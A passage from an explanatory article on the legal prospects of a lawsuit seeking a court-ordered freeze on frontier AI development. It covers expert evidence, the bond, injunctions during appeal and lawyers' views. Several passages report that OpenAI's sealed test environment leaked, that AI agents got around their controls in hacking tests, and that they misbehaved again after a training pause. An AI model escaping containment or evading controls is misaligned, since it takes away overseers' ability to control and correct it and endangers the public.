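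A judge would not decide the motion by this formula, because the plaintiffs have to show that they may win and that the danger is more than speculation before its size counts for much. The calculation is still useful because it shows that two reasonable people can agree about the danger of AI and disagree about the freeze simply by having different catastrophes in mind.

### Judging experts who disagree about the end of the world

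A judge can't settle such a dispute by personally checking the science, and hearing experts from both sides may only add to the confusion. Johnson points out that every physicist in the collider cases had a stake in the outcome, because each feared for either their career or the planet. Under the federal rules for screening expert evidence, judges consider whether a theory can be tested, but the only way to test the black hole theory was to run the collider.

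AI is easier in one respect, because engineers can test whether agents escape a sealed environment and repeat the test when the model improves, but nobody can test whether a much stronger system would kill everyone.

Johnson proposes that judges examine the people instead of the physics, because courts are used to judging human failings. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that broke the heat shield. A judge would consider four possible sources of error, and each can be applied to the AI companies.

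It helps the plaintiffs that AI developers rely on testing and have no mature theory to explain why a model that behaves well today will behave well when it is stronger. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb had such a theory for their weapon, but in 1954 they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

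OpenAI's sealed environment leaked, so its engineers had made at least one serious error. A judge would want to know whether the other four companies had outsiders check their sealed environments.

Internal messages would show whether OpenAI's employees raised concerns before the July attack and what their managers did about them. A judge can understand these messages without knowing how a neural network works.

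**Bias and influence.** People who own shares in a company have a financial reason to trust its models. The plaintiffs' experts may have built their reputations on warning about AI. Even an executive's warning can be self-serving, because calling a product dangerous also suggests that it is powerful.

This approach would help a judge decide whose assurances to trust. Under it, the public evidence counts heavily against OpenAI but is much less informative about Google, Meta or SpaceX. The approach can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because luck and mistakes also affect the outcome, however careful a laboratory is. It also supports fixing the failings it finds, for example by bringing in outside inspectors, more than it supports a ceiling on capability.

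Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, warns that scientists can shield an experiment from challenge by choosing how to frame the question of risk. An AI company could do this by assessing one model at a time. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so each assessment finds little to worry about, and nobody assesses how the danger grows across the series. The nonprofits' request would at least make the court consider the series as a whole. Johnson insists that courts "can and must evaluate these risks", but *The Black Hole Case* warns that if judges halted any project they could not understand, a frivolous objector could stop any sufficiently complicated science.

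### The bond

California's Code of Civil Procedure section 529 would require the nonprofits to post a bond, which would cover the companies' losses only up to an amount set by the judge. The companies would have five days after receiving the order to object that the bond is too small. If the nonprofits then failed to provide a sufficient bond in time, the judge would have to cancel the injunction. The statute's exemption for public authorities doesn't cover nonprofits.

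The sums at stake are far beyond the four plaintiffs' means. Public Citizen's yearly budget is in the tens of millions of dollars. A 1% fall in the price of Anthropic's November share offering would have cost the company about $640 million. If a judge estimated the five companies' losses before trial at $10 billion, a bond for that amount would cost $100 million a year at a 1% rate, and the bonding company would probably demand assets as security too.

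The judge could set a low bond, since section 529 leaves the amount to the court and losses before trial are hard to estimate. Judges can also waive the bond for plaintiffs who are too poor to get one, though established organisations would have trouble qualifying. But a token bond would leave the companies with almost no compensation if the freeze proved a mistake, so they would object. A rich donor could put up a full bond but would risk losing all of it.

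Attorney General Bonta is much better placed than the nonprofits to seek a freeze because he would not have to post a bond. He would also benefit from the presumption of public harm, but he has not asked for a freeze.

### What would happen during an appeal

The companies would appeal at once. Whether the order stayed in force during the appeal would depend mostly on whether it prohibited conduct or required action. Justice Kruger (2021) explained in *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* that an order prohibiting conduct ordinarily stays in force, because lifting it would let the defendant do the damage the plaintiff sued to prevent. An order requiring action is automatically suspended, so that nobody has to make a change that the law may turn out not to require.

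In *Daly*, a judge ordered a county board to remove one of its members and seat a replacement chosen by the governor. The California Supreme Court held that the order required the board to act, so the appeal suspended it and the member kept her seat in the meantime. Justice Kruger compared it with a 1964 case in which Paramount had won an order for the actress Bette Davis to return for another day of filming while she was making a film for someone else. An appeal suspended that order too, because it required her to act.

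Judges look at what an order does as well as how it is worded. A 1916 decision about streetcars suggests that stopping a training run already under way would not legally count as a change, even though it sounds like one. San Francisco was running more cars on a private company's tracks than the company thought their agreement allowed, and a judge ordered it to stop. The California Supreme Court treated the order as a prohibition even though the city had been running the cars for some time. A freeze on training would therefore most likely stay in force.

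An order to withdraw a model released since the filing, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to classify as either a prohibition or an order to act. OpenAI would argue that the order required it to dismantle a working service. The plaintiffs could cite a case that Kruger mentions, in which a dealer had to stop displaying mobile homes for sale. Removing the homes already on display was incidental to the prohibition and did not make it an order to act.

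Under this rule, an appeal would probably suspend the parts of the injunction that make it enforceable, because they require companies to give an overseer access, keep a working copy of the baseline model, run tests and file reports. The ban on stronger models would remain, but nobody inside the companies would check that they obeyed it. Requiring the overseer's approval in advance, which also makes a breach easier to prove, would avoid this problem if the judge worded it as a prohibition: *no large training run may start unless the overseer has inspected the plans*. A company that refused to let the overseer in could not start such a run. Another reason to prefer this wording is that judges examine an early order more strictly when it requires action that changes the existing situation, according to the law firm Severson.

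Either the trial judge or the appeals court can suspend even a pure prohibition during an appeal if the case raises difficult legal questions and the defendant would otherwise lose the benefit of winning. In August 2020, at the request of the state and three cities, a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. The companies threatened to shut down in California, and the appeals court suspended the order hours before it was due to take effect. That court upheld the order in October, but in November voters passed a measure that let the companies keep their drivers as contractors. A freeze on frontier AI would raise harder legal questions and cost more than the Uber and Lyft order, so an appeals court would very likely suspend it too, at least for a few weeks.

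### What lawyers expect

Before the nonprofits filed their suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether anyone could sue over an existential threat from AI before disaster struck. Attorneys were sceptical, and the headline gave their answer as "Not So Fast". Johnson had predicted in 2009 that many judges, perhaps most, would look for a procedural way to dispose of a doomsday case without deciding how great the danger was, and the collider suits ended that way.

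Few independent lawyers appear to have assessed this complaint in public. The commentator Hetzscholdt finds its evidence that AI systems get around their controls credible, but its claims about human extinction speculative. A judge would likely take roughly the same view and would probably deny a motion for the general freeze, because the freeze depends on the extinction claims and the credible evidence concerns hacking.

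The nonprofits would have a much better chance with a motion to keep hacking tests offline under outside inspection. OpenAI could still oppose it, because the company says it already tests offline, and under *Scripps Health v. Marin* (1999) a California judge can issue an injunction only if the past wrong is reasonably likely to happen again. The plaintiffs could reply that OpenAI's agents misbehaved again in September, after the first pause in training.
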